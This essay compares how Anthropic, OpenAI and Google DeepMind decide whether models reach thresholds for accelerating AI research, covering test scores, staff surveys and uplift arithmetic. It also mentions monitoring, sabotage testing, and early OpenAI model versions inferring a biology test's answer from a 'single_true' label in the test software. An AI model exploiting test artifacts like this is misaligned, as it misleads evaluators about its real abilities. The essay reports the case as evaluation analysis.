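Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached High "rather than dodging". OpenAI had increased monitoring and checked the model's alignment, but Mowshowitz did not expect these safeguards to be enough in the cases that mattered most.

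The admission may also have been less disruptive for OpenAI than it would have been a year earlier. GPT-6 Astra's cyberattack abilities had already led the company to encrypt the model's weights, monitor all of its tool use, and require alignment tests before internal use. A High rating for AI research requires stronger security but doesn't prevent a release.

Outsiders can very roughly check one indicator for OpenAI's Critical level, a generation of progress in about 4 weeks instead of the 20 it took in 2024. The cards for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 came out 8 and then 11 weeks apart. If each step counted as a full generation, the pace would be about 2.5 times and then just under 2 times that of 2024, well short of the indicator's five times. But these steps may be smaller than OpenAI's example of a generation, o1 to o3, and companies can move release dates for commercial reasons.

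### Can a test score show that a model is as useful as an engineer?

If High still meant that a model helps every researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would, the November rating was a claim about uplift, and none of the five tests measures uplift.

The most direct evidence would come from a trial. OpenAI could randomly give some researchers the new model and others a human engineer, with everyone otherwise limited to 2024 tools, and compare what they achieved over several months. This would be extremely expensive, and many researchers would probably refuse to take part, as developers did in METR's second trial.

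A less demanding option is to ask researchers whether they would rather keep the model or exchange it for a mid-career engineer. They know from experience what an engineer contributes, so this is probably easier to answer than how many times more productive the model makes them. Their answers could still be wrong, since people who overestimate how much AI helps them would also be too reluctant to give it up.

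OpenAI would need to know how its researchers spend their time to convert a test score into uplift. If they spend a fifth of it on bugs like those in the debugging test, and GPT-6 Astra instantly removes 78% of that work, Amdahl's law implies they would be 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2 × 0.78) = 1.18x as fast. If they spent half their time on such bugs, they would be 1.64x as fast with the same test score. Raising the score to 100% would only increase the first figure to 1.25x. Time spent checking the model's answers would reduce the real gain. OpenAI's records of how its researchers divide their time may already contain much of the data for this calculation.

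The definition also suggests that OpenAI's High level requires a smaller speedup than Anthropic's threshold, which requires progress to be 100% faster. Giving every researcher an extra engineer would at most double OpenAI's research labour. In Greenblatt's central model, doubling the labour makes overall progress about 31% faster. If a team's speed grows only with the square root of its size, the extra engineers are equivalent to a 1.41x serial acceleration, and progress is about 14% faster.

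By this rough measure, Anthropic may have had a model at OpenAI's High level long before November. Greenblatt guessed that Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a serial labour acceleration of 1.55x in April, more than 1.41x. The comparison isn't exact, because Greenblatt's figure is relative to having no AI, while OpenAI's definition is relative to 2024.

### Google DeepMind's inference from a low score

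Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied its thresholds. It used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a person several hours, but left out two tasks that need internet access. The model had 16 two-hour attempts at each of the other five. Google DeepMind counted the best attempt on four tasks. It used the average on the fifth because the model couldn't see its own score there and so couldn't have picked its best attempt.

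Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the other three. Its combined score was still "substantially below" the alert threshold, a lower threshold meant to warn that a model might reach the real one before the next assessment.

Taking the best of 16 attempts favors the model. A model with a 5% chance of an excellent result on each attempt has a 1 − 0.95^16 = 56% chance of getting at least one. This makes a low score more convincing, as a rule-out test should. A high score would be harder to interpret, because real research often has no automatic score that identifies the best attempt. The two-hour limit could instead understate the ability of a model that does its best work over a day or more.

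Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro could not automate a research team's work. It then inferred that the model could not substantially accelerate AI progress either. It argued that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what researchers do, so a model that scores low even there is unlikely to speed up research much.

The second conclusion is much weaker than the first because RE-Bench tests how well a model works alone, not how much it helps people. Anthropic's staff had already reported getting 50% more done in August 2025, and a low score on autonomous tasks is not enough to show that they were wrong.

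Google DeepMind's acceleration level also depends on whether progress has already sped up, which no test of a model on its own can establish. Google's current framework allows evidence about the company's own acceleration, but the report's section on machine-learning research includes none. The outside testers described there checked whether the model could sabotage AI research, not whether it made that research faster.

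Once scores rise, developers also can't use low scores as evidence that a model is below the threshold. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz writes that Google reported gains in machine-learning research for that model, including some impressive results, but judged it too inconsistent to qualify, and complains that Google gave no details. Inconsistency is a good reason to doubt that a model can replace a team, but a weaker reason to doubt that it speeds researchers up, because they can discard bad attempts if they can recognise them.

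If Google DeepMind can't decide whether a model has reached a threshold, it can label the model "cannot rule out" for that level and add safeguards accordingly. It initially could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached a threshold for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, though further analysis showed that the model hadn't. The same label would be reasonable for a model that passed the RE-Bench alert threshold if the company had no good evidence about internal uplift.

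### Tests and staff evidence compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Replacing all researchers, or doubling the pace of progress | High: an engineer's help for every researcher | Automating any research team, or substantially faster progress |
| Main evidence | Staff surveys, later an engineering test, a capability index and internal indicators | Five research tests (GPT-6 Astra) | Five RE-Bench tasks (Gemini 3 Pro) |
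| Internal uplift | Considered, but largely redacted by August | Not in the GPT-6 Astra assessment | Not in the Gemini 3 Pro assessment |
| Verdict | Below, September 2026 | High, November 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Below, November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) |

A company can give every model the same test, whereas Anthropic changed its survey question and sample between models. But outsiders can repeat only some of these tests. RE-Bench is public, so anyone with access to a Gemini model can check Google DeepMind's result. The debugging test uses OpenAI's internal experiments and KernelGen 1P uses OpenAI's hardware, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI's reported results, much as they have to trust Anthropic's surveys.

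Tests can contain errors that only somebody with the full records would notice. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target and wasn't supposed to know that only one did. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some early versions of the model had worked this out from a label in the test software containing "single_true". METR found the missing answer in Anthropic's February survey only because Anthropic had shared material that wasn't public.

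Saturation will probably soon be a problem for OpenAI's debugging test. GPT-6 Astra left only nine bugs unsolved, so the test has little room to distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from a much stronger successor. Even a perfect score would fall far short of establishing the Critical level, which also requires good judgement about what to research. Staff who work with a model can observe that judgement over several months, even if they are poor at estimating how much time the model saves them.

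In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's system card for that model "a light read" that lacks many things found in Anthropic's. For AI research, the most useful addition would be the data OpenAI already collects on its researchers' output and time. If research sped up while test scores stayed below the threshold, readers could then see this and ask which kind of evidence OpenAI had based its rating on.
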